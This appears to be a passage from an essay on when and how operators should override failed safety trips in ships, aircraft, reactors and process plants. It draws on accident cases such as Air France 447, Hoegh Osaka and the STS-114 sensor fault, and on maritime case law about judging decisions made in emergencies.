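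Distance makes the task even harder. Lynch (2025), in *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, notes that people who operate crewless ships from shore lose the physical cues they would have on board and depend more on the technology. An engineer ashore couldn't hear a bearing knock or smell hot oil, and would have to judge a failed sensor by other sensors, which might share its power supply or data link.

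### One decider or two

The main arguments for letting one person decide are that it is faster and makes clear who is responsible and whose order to follow. The arguments for requiring a second person's agreement are that people make mistakes and that pressure to keep a ship or plant running biases them towards approving overrides. A colleague who is less absorbed in the problem may notice something the first person missed, for example that two gauges share a cable and could fail together.

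Requiring two people to agree on an override works like requiring two sensors to agree. Suppose each person independently approves 10% of harmful overrides and refuses 10% of needed ones. Together they would approve only 1% of harmful overrides, but they would block 19% of needed ones.

Whether that is an improvement depends on where the ship is. These are the expected losses from wrong decisions, using the invented costs from before and assuming a 50% chance that the oil has gone.

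| Situation | Loss if the engine stays stopped needlessly (S) | Loss if it runs without oil (R) | Expected loss, one decider | Expected loss, both must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the rocks | $30 million | $2 million | $1.6 million | $2.86 million |
| In open sea | $0.1 million | $2 million | $105,000 | $19,500 |

In open sea, requiring a second person's agreement cuts the expected loss by about four-fifths. Near the rocks, the same requirement nearly doubles the expected loss, even if the consultation takes no time, because wrongly refusing the override is the worse mistake there. If running the engine could kill people, so that R was 300, a second person's agreement would be worth requiring even near the rocks, if the ship had time for it.

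The benefit shrinks if the two people aren't independent. Two engineers who read the same inaccurate gauge will probably agree, and so will two managers who both answer for the same schedule. The ISM Code requires companies to appoint a "designated person" ashore with direct access to top management. That person could resist commercial pressure better than the master's immediate subordinate, but can help only if there is time to call.

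| Time before serious harm | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| Seconds | Designers and procedure writers, in advance |
| A few minutes | The trained person at the controls, who informs the master at once |
| Ten minutes or more | The master, after hearing the engineer; a second person's agreement where stopping does little harm or running could kill |
| Hours | The master, with advice from the company ashore |

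These times are based roughly on the masters' estimates, and a large ship with a long walk to the bridge would need longer times. The restrictions make sense only for releasing overrides. Anyone who sees smoke from a bearing should be able to stop the engine without asking, unless the ship is somewhere like the headland, where stopping is dangerous.

A person who has to act alone can still get a second opinion afterwards. The engineer could restart the engine on her own authority and call the chief engineer, who would confirm or reverse the decision within, say, ten minutes. This doesn't delay the restart, and it limits how long one person's mistake can last.

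### Air France flight 447

On the evening of 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. According to BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, the captain left the cockpit to rest at around 2:02 in the morning, with two copilots at the controls. He had only implied that the copilot flying the aircraft, who had considerably less experience than the other, was to stand in for him.

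At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, so the readings no longer agreed. The flight controls also switched to a mode without stall protection. By default, the aircraft handed control to a person when it lost the signal.

The pilot had to do very little. In this mode the aircraft would stay nearly level if he did not move the stick forwards or backwards, and the procedure for unreliable airspeed relied on keeping the nose angle and engine thrust at suitable values. But the aircraft was rolling to the right in turbulence. As the pilot tried to correct the roll with large stick movements, he also pulled the nose up, to 11 degrees within ten seconds. His colleague said that they had lost the speeds, but neither called for the procedure. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, slowed down and stalled.

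None of the three speed displays was wrong for much more than a minute, and the left one recovered after 29 seconds. By then the crew's own inputs were more dangerous than the missing readings. BEA concluded that the pilots probably never understood that they had simply lost airspeed information. The computers had rejected the speed measurements, but the screens showed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust.

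The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. It then stopped, although the stall was getting worse, because the system treated its angle-of-attack readings as invalid below a measured speed of 60 knots and could not sound the warning without them. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he apparently responded by pulling up, which stopped the warning.

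The other pilot began calling the captain at 2:10:50, and the captain returned to the cockpit about 52 seconds later, far quicker than the three minutes that ships' masters reported. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing everyone on board.

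Confusion about command made matters worse. The more experienced copilot quickly took the lead after the autopilot disconnected, but nobody formally transferred command to him. Shortly before the captain returned, this copilot took control of the aircraft, and the other pilot took it back almost at once without saying so. Later, both moved their sticks at the same time, and neither was effectively checking the other.

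Other crews might well have responded as the two copilots did. The copilots had no in-flight training at high altitude in manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Their simulator exercises followed known scripts, and they had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, where they expected the warning. BEA also found that crews in earlier incidents had often failed to apply the procedure and had tended to treat stall warnings as false. Airbus, the airline and the regulators knew that the probes could ice up. They had concentrated on replacing them and believed that the procedure would keep flights safe in the meantime. The first Air France aircraft to get the new probes received them on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off.

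DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that a Paris appeals court convicted both companies of corporate manslaughter on 21 May 2026, overturning their 2023 acquittal. The court called them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum of €225,000. Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* adds that the court blamed a failure to deal sooner with known risks, including icing and inadequate pilot training. Both companies said they would appeal.

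### Limiting the override

If the master orders her to run the engine, the engineer should first limit the override to the low oil pressure trip. A switch that cancels every shutdown would also disable the overspeed trip, even though only the oil pressure sensor is broken and the ship's instruments can still measure engine speed. She is likely to need the overspeed trip in a gale, because a propeller that lifts out of the water lets the engine race.

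The engineer should also name one person to watch the substitute evidence: the pump's ammeter, the bearing temperatures and the bilge. That person should have no other duties and should have clear instructions on when to stop the engine. On flight 447, the pilot who wasn't flying spent time reading out messages when he could have been monitoring the flight path.

If nobody in particular is assigned to keep watch, each person can assume that someone else is doing it. After flight 447 disappeared, the controller on the Brazilian side expected his colleague in Dakar to call if the aircraft failed to arrive. The controller in Dakar was waiting to hear from a third centre, on the island of Sal. The first formal alert went out about six hours after the crew's next radio call was due. The delay probably caused no deaths, given the speed of the impact.

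The order should state when the override ends, because the reasons for it can disappear while nothing changes in the engine room. The engineer was right to run the engine near the rocks, but once the ship has enough sea room, a steady ammeter is no longer enough reason to keep running it, and she should stop the engine. Without a stated condition, she might keep running it without protection all the way to port because it hadn't failed yet. Houston similarly restored Challenger's temperature limits as soon as the shuttle could reach Europe on one engine. The master might order her to stop the engine once the ship is five miles offshore, or after 30 minutes unless he renews the order. She should also stop it earlier if the ammeter falls, unless the ship would certainly be lost without the engine.

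A visible sign should state exactly what is off. Flight 447's screens displayed a message that protections were lost, although some remained, and only a small red flag beside the speed scale distinguished this mode from milder ones. The BEA noted that this made it hard to work out what the aircraft would still do for the pilots. On the ship, a light marked "low oil pressure shutdown off" is much more useful than one marked "override", and there should be one on the bridge as well as in the engine room. Otherwise the master may plan the next hour assuming the engine is still protected.

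If the engineer turns the override off while the broken sensor still reads zero, the engine will stop at once. Before she switches the protection back on, she has to replace the sensor, test that the trip responds at its limit, and warn the bridge. The protection should also return only when someone deliberately restores it, because an operator who sees a function return by itself may reasonably assume that the fault has gone. On flight 447, the autopilot could not have come back on unless a pilot pressed a button, but the flight directors, green bars that guide the pilot's steering, vanished and came back several times by themselves. BEA thought their return made them look trustworthy, and that they may have influenced how the pilot responded to the stall warning.

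Finally, the engineer should record when the override began and ended, what she disabled, what evidence she had and who agreed. During the emergency she can note the time and a few words, then complete the entry later. Without a record, the next watch may not know that the sensor failed, and the company can't tell whether the problem is limited to one ship or affects the whole fleet. Crews who lost their airspeed readings before flight 447 often reported the incidents too vaguely for anyone to analyse them properly, so the airline and the manufacturer had less chance to notice that pilots weren't applying the procedure.

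### The time and training it takes

Someone has to be able to notice the fault, reach the controls, decide and get the machine to respond before the harm becomes irreversible. If the ship is half a nautical mile from the rocks and drifting towards them at three knots, it will ground in ten minutes. If the engine needs two minutes to restart and another two to stop the drift, six remain. A master who takes three minutes to reach the bridge and understand the problem has three left to decide. If he would take seven, he would be too late, and the engineer needs authority to act without him.

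A company can measure these times in drills, and it should plan around the slow results, because some crews may not finish in time even when the average is fast enough. It should also make sure the engineer knows what the switch disables, how long the bearings are likely to last without oil, and which instruments she can use instead. The ISM Code requires companies to familiarise crews with their duties and to hold emergency drills, but it leaves each company to identify the emergencies. Viking Sky's crew had held drills, but none of them covered a blackout without a standby generator.

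The drills should include some failures that the crew do not expect, since surprise contributed much to the crash of flight 447 and scripted exercises had not prepared the pilots for it. Some drills should simulate a failed sensor and others a real loss of oil, or engineers will learn that pressing the switch is always right. BEA doubted that simulators could fully reproduce the shock and variety of real failures, so even a well-trained crew will probably be slower in a real emergency. If a crew can't finish the drill with time to spare, written authority to override will not save the ship, and the company should ask for a different default, such as slowing the engine and sounding an alarm.

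## Operating on purpose with an instrument out of service

The engineer off the headland had only minutes because her sensor broke in a gale. If it had broken the day before, with the ship in port, she could have ordered a new one, asked the engine's manufacturer for advice, or persuaded the master to wait for better weather. The emergency permissions would not cover a master who wanted to sail anyway, because a ship in port is in no immediate danger.

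Leaving the engine stopped in port only delays the ship, but doing so in a gale may sink it. Anyone deciding whether to sail with a broken sensor should therefore consider the bad choices somebody may face later because of it.

Still, regulators allow ships and aircraft to operate with some known faults under certain conditions. Requiring everything to work before departure would strand ships in ports with no technicians and ground aircraft for a broken reading light.

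### How four fields allow it

Regulation 16 of SOLAS chapter V covers navigation equipment, such as radars, compasses and echo sounders. If any of it fails where repair facilities are not readily available, the fault alone does not make the ship unseaworthy or justify delaying it. The master must take the "inoperative equipment or unavailable information" into account in planning and making a safe voyage to a port that can do the repair. A master without radar might wait for daylight and clear weather, post an extra lookout and avoid busy channels. The regulation does not permit months of trading with a broken radar. It also doesn't cover the engineer's oil sensor, which is engine equipment. To operate with that sensor broken, the owner would normally need the classification society's agreement, with a date for the repair.

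Airlines use a minimum equipment list, which names the items that may be out of order when an aircraft departs. The regulator approves a master list for each aircraft type, and each airline's own list may be stricter but not looser. Anything not on the list that the aircraft needs for safe flight must work. Each entry has a repair deadline, commonly three, ten or 120 days, and often a condition. For example, if a fuel gauge has failed, mechanics may have to measure the fuel in that tank by hand before each flight. The people who write the list have months to consider what a second failure would do, which a captain at the gate would have to judge in minutes. The captain can still refuse an aircraft that the list allows.

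A US reactor's technical specifications give the plant a fixed time to repair a failed item, after which the plant must take a stated action, often shutting down. If a pump needs 80 hours of work and the limit is 72, the plant can ask for a notice of enforcement discretion, in which the regulator decides not to enforce that requirement for a short period. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2019) explains that a reactor is safest when either running at power or shut down, and that moving between the two can add risk. Running for eight more hours with a broken pump may therefore be safer than a forced shutdown.

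To get one of these notices, the licence holder must show that it could not reasonably have avoided the problem and has no time to get the plant's licence amended. It must also understand the cause, including whether the same fault could affect similar equipment, and offset the added risk. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not grant these notices for planned maintenance, for convenience, or after the licence holder has already broken its licence. The head of the regional office decides, with agreement from headquarters, and the licence holder must obey its licence while it waits. Requests for more than five days should be rare. Even if the regulator grants the notice, it can still penalise the licence holder for whatever made the notice necessary.

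IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants such as refineries, lets a plant run with a safety function bypassed if a hazard analysis shows that compensating measures reduce the risk enough. The plant must authorise and log each bypass and set a maximum time for it. A technician testing a pressure transmitter might bypass the automatic shutdown it triggers for an hour while an operator watches a separate gauge beside the shutdown button.

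| Field | Time limit | What stands in for the missing equipment | Who agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships' navigation equipment | The voyage to a port that can repair it | The master's plan for the voyage | Mainly the master |
| Airliners | A number of days set for each item | Conditions written in the list | The regulator and airline in advance; the captain may refuse |
| US reactors | The repair time in the licence, plus a few days at the regulator's discretion | Measures that leave no net increase in risk | The regulator, for any extension |
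| Process plants | A maximum set for each bypass | Measures that a hazard analysis has found adequate | The plant's own management |

Process plants have the least outside control over individual bypasses. The managers who approve a bypass are usually also responsible for production, so plants have to rely on the log and the time limit for much of the control that a regulator provides for a reactor.

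### What a bypass adds to the risk

If the pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once in ten years and its automatic trip fails 1 time in 100, the expected number of accidents is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001 a year. If the plant bypasses the trip for one day each year without a substitute, any dangerous rise on that day causes an accident.

| Bypass each year | Accidents a year during the bypass | Accidents a year in the remaining time | Total | Increase |
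|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.00100 | 0.00100 | None |
| One day, no replacement | 0.00027 | 0.00100 | 0.00127 | 27% |
| One week, no replacement | 0.00192 | 0.00098 | 0.00290 | 190% |
| One week, with a watch that misses 1 danger in 10 | 0.00019 | 0.00098 | 0.00117 | 17% |
| One week, with a watch that misses 1 danger in 100 | 0.00002 | 0.00098 | 0.00100 | None |

A single unprotected week nearly triples the yearly total. To restore the original figure, a person watching a gauge would have to be as reliable as the automatic trip, which is hard to sustain for seven days. The gauge must also be independent of the bypassed transmitter, or watching it provides no protection.

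It is often easier to make the danger rarer as well. If running the vessel at lower pressure cut dangerous rises to a tenth of their usual rate, a watch that missed 1 in 10 would be good enough, since 0.01 × 0.1 is again 0.001. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts compensating measures that make a triggering event less likely, keep the remaining equipment available, or make the operators more likely to respond successfully.

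Yearly averages don't show how concentrated the risk is. On the unprotected day, the chance of an accident is about 1 in 3,650, a hundred times higher than on a normal day, and people working beside the vessel bear most of that risk. But stopping the plant may be risky too. If a shutdown and restart had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an accident, an unprotected bypass would add less risk than stopping only if it lasted less than about nine hours. With a watch that misses 1 danger in 10, that limit would rise to about four days.

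The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a similar calculation. It multiplies the increase in the yearly chance of core damage by the length of the extension, and compares the result with a guide of 5 in 10 million. Suppose a failed pump raises the yearly chance from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Five extra days add about 2.7 in 10 million to the chance of core damage, and ten days add 5.5 in 10 million, slightly over the guide. The Commission does not treat the guide as a pass mark, which is sensible because the inputs are so uncertain.

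### Hoegh Osaka

All of this assumes that somebody carries out the compensating measure. On the car carrier Hoegh Osaka, nobody did so reliably.

The 180-metre ship Hoegh Osaka left Southampton for Bremerhaven on the evening of 3 January 2015, with 24 crew and a pilot. About an hour later, while turning round the Bramble Bank, it listed more than 40 degrees to starboard, lost propulsion and steering, and drifted onto the bank. Everyone survived, though one person was seriously hurt. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *The listing, flooding and grounding of Hoegh Osaka* (2016) concludes that the ship had left port with too little stability, and that the cargo probably shifted because of the list rather than causing it.

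Ships carry seawater in ballast tanks to adjust their balance and stability. Hoegh Osaka had remote gauges for these tanks, but all except one had been out of order since July 2014, when Wallem took over the ship's management. Wallem's managers knew about the gauges but gave the repair low priority because the crew could still measure each tank by hand. Measuring by hand was a reasonable substitute in principle, and Wallem's rules required it every day.

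The chief officer didn't take soundings regularly. He multiplied the minutes a pump had run by its capacity of 7 tonnes a minute, and added the result to his previous figure for the tank. He falsified the sounding records to satisfy the rule requiring daily soundings.

He started each estimate from the last one, so any error carried forward. If the pump really moved 6 tonnes a minute, an hour's pumping would put the record 60 tonnes out, and the error would remain until somebody measured the tank with a tape. He also adjusted the tank figures when the calculated draught, the depth of the hull in the water, disagreed with the observed one. Like the adjustments to Viking Sky's oil gauges, this removed a disagreement that could have exposed the error. For 17 December, his ballast log listed about 5,080 tonnes on board, while a stability record listed 4,137. On the night of the accident, his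 total was 635 tonnes out.

Several other errors made the ship less stable. Southampton had become the first European loading port instead of the last, but the loading plan had not changed. It filled the upper decks and left space on the lower ones for cargo from Germany. The ship was also low on fuel, which it stored near the bottom of the hull. The cargo weighed 265 tonnes more than the final tally, and the crew let the loading computer place every vehicle's weight at deck level, so the cargo's calculated centre of gravity was 2.2 metres too low.

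Even with these errors, a calculation using the final cargo figures before departure might have kept the ship in port. That morning, the chief officer had reportedly used the planned cargo to calculate the metacentric height, a measure of a ship's initial resistance to tipping, and got 1.46 metres. He did not start on the final cargo figures until the ship was under way. Using his ballast figures and the final tally, the Marine Accident Investigation Branch calculated that he would have got 1.29 metres, below the required minimum of 1.34. The ship's actual stability was much worse, but even this narrow failure would have been reason enough to stay at the quay and measure the tanks.

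The crew also had a physical warning. When they lifted the stern ramp before departure, the ship listed about 7 degrees instead of the usual 1 or 2. The chief officer moved ballast to bring it upright, and the ship sailed.

A crew that took soundings and finished the calculation could have managed without the gauges. But instead of reading a panel, they would have had to measure the tanks with a tape, and repeat the measurements as they moved ballast during loading. The managers accepted that extra work but did not make sure that anyone was doing it. *Inadequate Stability*, from the Maritime and Port Authority of Singapore, where the ship was registered, similarly criticises the crew for assuming ballast levels without physically checking them. Wallem had the gauges repaired before the ship returned to service, and told its other car carriers not to rely on pumping time alone.

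### The space shuttle's fuel sensors

In July 2005, NASA had to decide whether to fly the shuttle Discovery with an instrument fault it could not explain. The mission, STS-114, would be the first shuttle flight since the loss of Columbia in 2003.

Four sensors near the bottom of the shuttle's hydrogen tank registered "wet" while liquid hydrogen covered them and "dry" when it didn't. If the tank ran low, the flight computers were to shut down the main engines before the hydrogen ran out, because engines fed only with oxygen could burn or explode. A broken circuit registered as wet, so the default was to keep the engines running if a signal was lost. This reduced the chance of an unneeded shutdown, which would probably have forced an emergency landing across the Atlantic. But nobody could detect in flight that a sensor had failed wet.

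Since the Challenger disaster of 1986, NASA's launch rules had required all four engine cut-off sensors to work. Spaceflight Now reported that two failed in a fuelling test in April 2005. NASA later gave Discovery a different tank, new cabling and another electronics box. On 13 July, sensor 2 kept reading wet when controllers sent a test command that should have made it read dry, and NASA called off the launch. *STS-114 Engine Cut-off Sensor Anomaly Technical Consultation Report* (Wilson, Kichak and colleagues, 2009) describes the investigation that followed. Engineers could not find the cause, partly because the fault occurred only when the shuttle was fuelled and ready for launch.

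The managers agreed to launch with three working sensors under narrow conditions. Engineers swapped the connections of sensors 2 and 4 at the electronics box, so that a repeat of the fault would help them locate it. If one of those two failed in the expected way, the launch could go ahead, but a failure of sensor 1 or 3 could stop it. The deputy programme manager, Wayne Hale, insisted that NASA had not changed its launch criteria and called the plan "a deviation" (Malik, 2005, *Shuttle Discovery May Launch Even if Sensor Glitch Recurs*).

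*STS-114*, a NASA case study (Ransom, 2012), describes the decision the managers faced and gives their reasons in an epilogue. The engineer who had designed the electronics box came out of retirement to advise them. He said he had included four sensors so that if one failed on the ground during a launch attempt, when nobody could repair it, three would remain for the flight. Two were enough to stop the engines. Ransom adds that an accident would have required two more sensor failures and a large hydrogen leak. The hydrogen sensors had never triggered an engine shutdown in the shuttle's history.

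The argument looks strong with invented figures. If each sensor independently has a 1% chance of failing wet, the chance of losing at least three of four is about 4 in a million. With one already lost, the chance of losing at least two of the other three is about 300 in a million, or 75 times higher. But losing these sensors matters only if the hydrogen also runs short. If that happened on one flight in a thousand, the combined risk would be about 3 in 10 million, which is negligible compared with NASA's record of two shuttles lost in 113 flights.

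The argument assumes that the sensors fail independently, which there was reason to doubt. Three different sensors had malfunctioned since April, and all four sent their signals to the same box. Before a launch countdown, NASA tested these sensors only in liquid nitrogen, which is about 100 degrees Fahrenheit warmer than liquid hydrogen. Wilson and colleagues noted that the need to keep the shuttle ready for launch had limited the search for the fault. Launching would destroy the evidence, because the tank breaks up after each flight. Harwood reported in *NASA's Shuttle Strategy* that some people asked whether NASA was putting its schedule and "go" fever ahead of safety.

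NASA would have struggled to meet the nuclear regulator's current standard for reactors, which calls for a well-understood cause and an assessment of whether related equipment could have the same fault. But waiting also had drawbacks, because engineers could fill a tank only a limited number of times and the fault might not have appeared in any of the tests.

On 26 July all four sensors worked and Discovery launched under the ordinary rule, so the flight provided no evidence about flying with only three working. Sensor faults returned in 2006, and NASASpaceflight's *Waiver issued in event of ECO sensor failure* (2006) describes a plan to launch with one hydrogen sensor failed wet. NASA relaxed the rule and kept flying without having explained the faults.

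NASA found the cause only after a fuelling test in December 2007, when two hydrogen sensors behaved erratically and a third failed in a state that read wet. By then engineers had added equipment that sends a pulse along a wire and times the echo from a break. They traced the breaks to the connector that carries the sensors' wires through the tank wall. In 2005, NASA had been reassured because sensors 1 and 2 used a different connector from sensors 3 and 4, but that separation gave no protection against a fault at the tank wall.

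The 2005 decision was defensible, mainly because a serious hydrogen shortage was very unlikely. The case for repeating it weakened each time the fault came back unexplained, since each return was further evidence of a shared cause.

### How exceptions become normal

When an exception causes no trouble, people readily take that as proof that it is safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the result the normalisation of deviance in her study of how NASA came to accept damage to the booster seals whose failure destroyed Challenger. Hoegh Osaka's chief officer had estimated the ship's ballast for five months without trouble, and believed his figures were accurate enough.

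An uneventful record is weak evidence of safety when the danger is rare. In the pressure vessel example, a plant could bypass the trip for 20 separate weeks, with nothing in its place, and still have about a 96% chance of no accident. For the plant to be 95% confident that a watch misses fewer than 1 danger in 100, the watch would have to catch about 300 in a row, which would take 3,000 years at one danger every ten years.

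Repeated bypasses add up, even when each looks no worse than the one before. A plant that bypasses its trip for one unprotected week every month has about 24 times the original accident rate. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* reports that several safety groups found NASA more likely to waive a requirement than to fix the problem. Most of the waivers in force in 2003 had been in place since NASA reviewed them after Challenger. Safety advocates, including investigators of the Columbia accident, thought the waivers were too numerous and too old for managers to fully understand the risk.

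Adding up the log entries reveals this drift. Managers should compare the hours that each safety function spends bypassed in a year with the hours that the risk calculation assumed. They should also review all open exceptions together, since a broken gauge and a shortage of crew may each be tolerable alone but not at the same time. They should be more suspicious of an old or recurring exception than of a new one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a plant to explain earlier instances of the same problem and why it did not get its licence amended then.

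Each exception, like an override, needs a stated end. Anyone who wants to extend it should have to make a new case, preferably to someone more senior than the person who first approved it.

Finally, someone other than the person carrying out the compensating measure has to check it. Hoegh Osaka's chief officer had ticked all 213 items on five checklists, and the master had not signed any of them as verified. A second officer could have exposed the false records in a few minutes by measuring with a tape.

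If a rule repeatedly needs exceptions, it may be too strict. The retired designer's account suggests that the four-sensor rule was stricter than the system required. NASA could have reviewed the rule and changed it between missions, when no shuttle was waiting on the launch pad.

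## How an override is judged afterwards

If the engineer off the headland runs the engine and the ship gets clear, a court, a regulator or her employer may later ask whether she should have. She had to decide within a few minutes, with a reading of zero on her screen, but they will have months to examine the failed sensor and the bearings.

### Four standards

At sea, the usual standard is ordinary good seamanship, meaning what a reasonably skilled and careful mariner would have done. *With Eyes Open into the Jaws of Death* (Bozzi, 2024), a study of collision law, says that courts consider what such a mariner knew or ought to have known at the time and ignore facts that emerged later. By that standard, a court could blame the engineer for not checking the pump's ammeter, if she had time, but not for being unaware of the oil pressure.

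The emergency permission for US nuclear plants doesn't define "reasonable action", so a reviewer would naturally compare the operator's decision with what a competent licensed operator would have done with the same training and the same blank instruments. This standard can excuse people who did harm by following bad training. At Three Mile Island, for example, a typical colleague with the same training might also have cut the flow of water. In such cases, the reviewer has to examine whoever wrote the training.

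Honest belief is a much weaker test, because it requires only that the operator sincerely thought the override was right. It isn't enough in collision law, where one judgment quoted by Bozzi holds that a master who breaks the rules from the best of motives is still at fault unless the breach was necessary. An employer might reasonably give sincerity more weight when deciding whether to keep the operator. But when the reading is missing, almost any belief about the danger is easy to hold and hard to disprove, so sincerity should not settle the matter.

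Legal definitions of recklessness vary, but they center on knowingly taking a serious risk without good reason. Running an engine that may have no oil is not reckless in itself if leaving it stopped is also dangerous. An engineer who avoided looking at the ammeter because she feared what it would show would come much closer to recklessness.

### The Bywell Castle

Courts also make an allowance for decisions taken in sudden danger. The best-known source of this allowance is the case of a collision on the Thames in 1878. *Manoeuvring in the Agony of the Moment* (Crosbie, 2008) quotes the judgments. The steamer Bywell Castle and the paddle steamer Princess Alice were on parallel courses and would have passed safely. When they were between 100 and 400 yards apart, the Princess Alice turned hard to port, across the other ship's bows. The Bywell Castle turned hard to starboard, straight towards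 her. The Princess Alice sank and hundreds of people died.

The trial court's nautical advisers called the Bywell Castle's turn the worst it could have made and thought the Princess Alice would otherwise have stayed afloat, and the court blamed both ships. In 1879 the Court of Appeal's advisers agreed that the turn was wrong but thought it had made no appreciable difference. That court blamed the Princess Alice alone.

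Lord Justice James said the lack of any effect was enough to decide the case, but lawyers remember the case for an opinion he added. He said that a ship that puts another in extreme peril through its own misconduct cannot complain if the other then makes a mistake, because nobody can expect "perfect presence of mind, accurate judgement, and promptitude" at such a moment.

Crosbie points out that the present Rule 17 discourages a stand-on vessel from turning to port for a ship on its port side, which would seem to leave only the turn the advisers condemned. But that part of the rule covers early action. At a few hundred yards, the Bywell Castle would probably have had to take whatever action would best avoid a collision. If the rules are still unclear 130 years later, it would be harsh to blame a captain who had seconds to choose.

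In *Dwarkanath Rai Mohan Chaudhuri vs The Rivers Steam Navigation Company* (Phillimore, 1917), the Privy Council applied the same allowance to a fire at Calcutta. At about 3.30 one morning in December 1912, a fire on one barge spread to another, the Jattrapore, moored alongside. The Jattrapore's commander could not release her stern mooring, and most of the owners' jute burned. At about 5.45, company officers arrived with tugs and easily lifted one end of the mooring off. The trial judge inferred that the commander could have done the same.

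Phillimore rejected the inference because the judge had assumed that releasing the cable was as easy at 3.30, with a fire alongside, as it was two hours later with tugs. By the time the officers arrived, the tide had probably eased and the tugs could take the strain off the cable. Even then, the cable jammed in the mooring buoy and somebody had to cut it with an axe.

The allowance applies only while the pressure lasts. In a case reported in Lloyd's Law Reports (1949), a yachtsman caused a collision with a paddle ferry and fell into the water. The ferry stopped its paddles, then restarted them and injured him. One issue on appeal was whether the emergency still existed when the paddles restarted. The engineer could face the same question if she kept the engine running without protection long after the ship was clear of the rocks.

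### When the operator helped to cause the danger

James was protecting a ship that somebody else had endangered. Courts do not generally extend the allowance to people whose own carelessness created the emergency. Phillimore seems to disagree, saying it makes no difference how the emergency came about, but the Jattrapore's commander had not started the fire, so the case didn't test the point. The two positions are compatible if a reviewer judges the earlier carelessness separately from the later decision.

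Suppose the engineer knew that her sensor had been cutting out for three weeks before the gale. When it finally stopped the engine off the headland, restarting may still have been her best choice. Her neglect of the repair would not mean that she should have let the ship drift ashore.

The decision to sail with the faulty sensor is judged separately from the restart. Suppose a repair would have cost $20,000, including a day's delay, and there was a 1% chance that the sensor would stop the engine somewhere dangerous, causing a $30 million loss. The expected loss from sailing was $300,000, 15 times the cost of the repair. Whoever chose to sail is responsible for the emergency, even if the restart was right.

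The Exchequer Court of Canada (1925) reasoned in much the same way about a steamship that had chosen to proceed in fog. When another ship appeared, the steamship reversed its engines and then drifted into a third vessel. The court held that the steamship had accepted the risk of meeting another ship by proceeding, and put all the blame on it.

The three weeks also weaken the case for making allowances for the restart itself, because a reviewer can fairly expect a better decision from an engineer who had that long to prepare. Even if the gale surprised her, the sensor had already failed and she had time to plan for running without it. She could have asked the manufacturer how long the bearings would last without oil, fitted a temporary gauge and agreed a plan with the master.

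If the operator reported the fault and the company refused to send a part, the company created the danger and she keeps most of the allowance, but she loses it if she told nobody. A dated defect report may matter more to her case than anything she did during the gale.

### The necessity defence

Someone who relies on The Bywell Castle asks a court to forgive a possible mistake. Someone who pleads necessity claims that breaking the rule was justified. Bozzi sets out the conditions for this defence in collision cases, which amount to an argument with three premises:

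1. There was an immediate and clear danger.
2. Departing from the rule was necessary to avoid it, and reasonably likely to work.
3. The departure went no further than it had to.

If all three premises hold, the departure was justified and the ship is not at fault for it. The ship that departed has to prove them. Bozzi writes mainly about the stand-on vessel's exceptions in Rule 17, but draws on older cases about the general exception that is now Rule 2(b). This law does not govern an engine's override switch. A court would probably judge the engineer under ordinary negligence law, though the same premises are a useful check on her reasoning.

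Bozzi's main example is a collision off Tianjin, China, on 29 August 2020. The container ship MSC Apollo had to keep clear of the FMG Sydney, but she made four small turns to port that put her on course to cross the Sydney's bows. The Sydney's master expected the Apollo to obey the rules eventually, and turned to starboard in stages to give her room. There was evidence that the ships would have missed each other, very narrowly, if the Sydney had held her course. The English court nevertheless held that the Sydney's turns were justified, because the Apollo's failure to keep clear had caused them.

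**Immediate danger.** By the time a danger is clear, it may be too late to avoid, and a person without a reading may never be able to prove that it was clear. In a nineteenth-century case, the captain of the steamship Tasmania saw a green light crossing ahead. He couldn't tell what kind of vessel it was or whether it was already giving way, so he held his course until it came into view about a minute later. The House of Lords did not blame him for waiting. The engineer can prove immediate danger more easily, because the ship's position and drift are enough to show that it was heading for the rocks. A nuclear operator whose failed instruments were the only evidence of danger would find this much harder.

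An override could be called "necessary" because nothing else would have worked, or because a skilled person would reasonably have thought so. Bozzi calls the test one of "actual necessity", yet many of the judgments cited depend on what a prudent seaman would have concluded at the time. The difference would matter if the engineer restarted the engine and somebody later proved that the anchor would have held. She would have a defence only under the second meaning, and only if the anchor had looked hopeless. That meaning is fairer, since she could not act on a fact that nobody knew. It also softens the strict reading of Rule 2(b) for an officer who missed a hidden alternative.

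It is also unsettled whether the defence covers an action that could only reduce the harm. One old case excluded a manoeuvre meant to soften an unavoidable collision. That reasoning is hard to justify, because it would deny a defence to an engineer who could only slow the ship before it struck, even if slowing it saved lives.

A proportionate response should leave some margin for error, because without a reading the engineer can't know how little would be enough. The collision rules call for course changes large enough for the other ship to notice. The court accepted the Sydney's gradual turns only because nearby traffic had left no room for a larger one. Under a sensible version of the premise, the engineer could use enough power to be fairly sure of clearing the rocks, but could not also disable the overspeed trip.

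### Knowing how it ended

All these standards require the reviewer to recover what the operator could have known. Experiments suggest that people do this badly.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes experiments in which students in Israel read short accounts of real events, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some groups were first told that one of these outcomes had occurred, though for three in four of those groups this was false. Students who were told no outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance, compared with 57% among those told that the British had won. In all 24 such comparisons, being told an outcome raised the average estimate of its probability, by 10.8 percentage points overall.

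In a second experiment, 80 students had to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but they still overestimated its likelihood by 9.2 points on average. In a third, 94 students tried to predict the answers of other students who had not been told the outcome. Those who knew it overestimated by 8.7 points. Trying to disregard the outcome hardly helped in either experiment, and the third task is close to that of someone reviewing an override.

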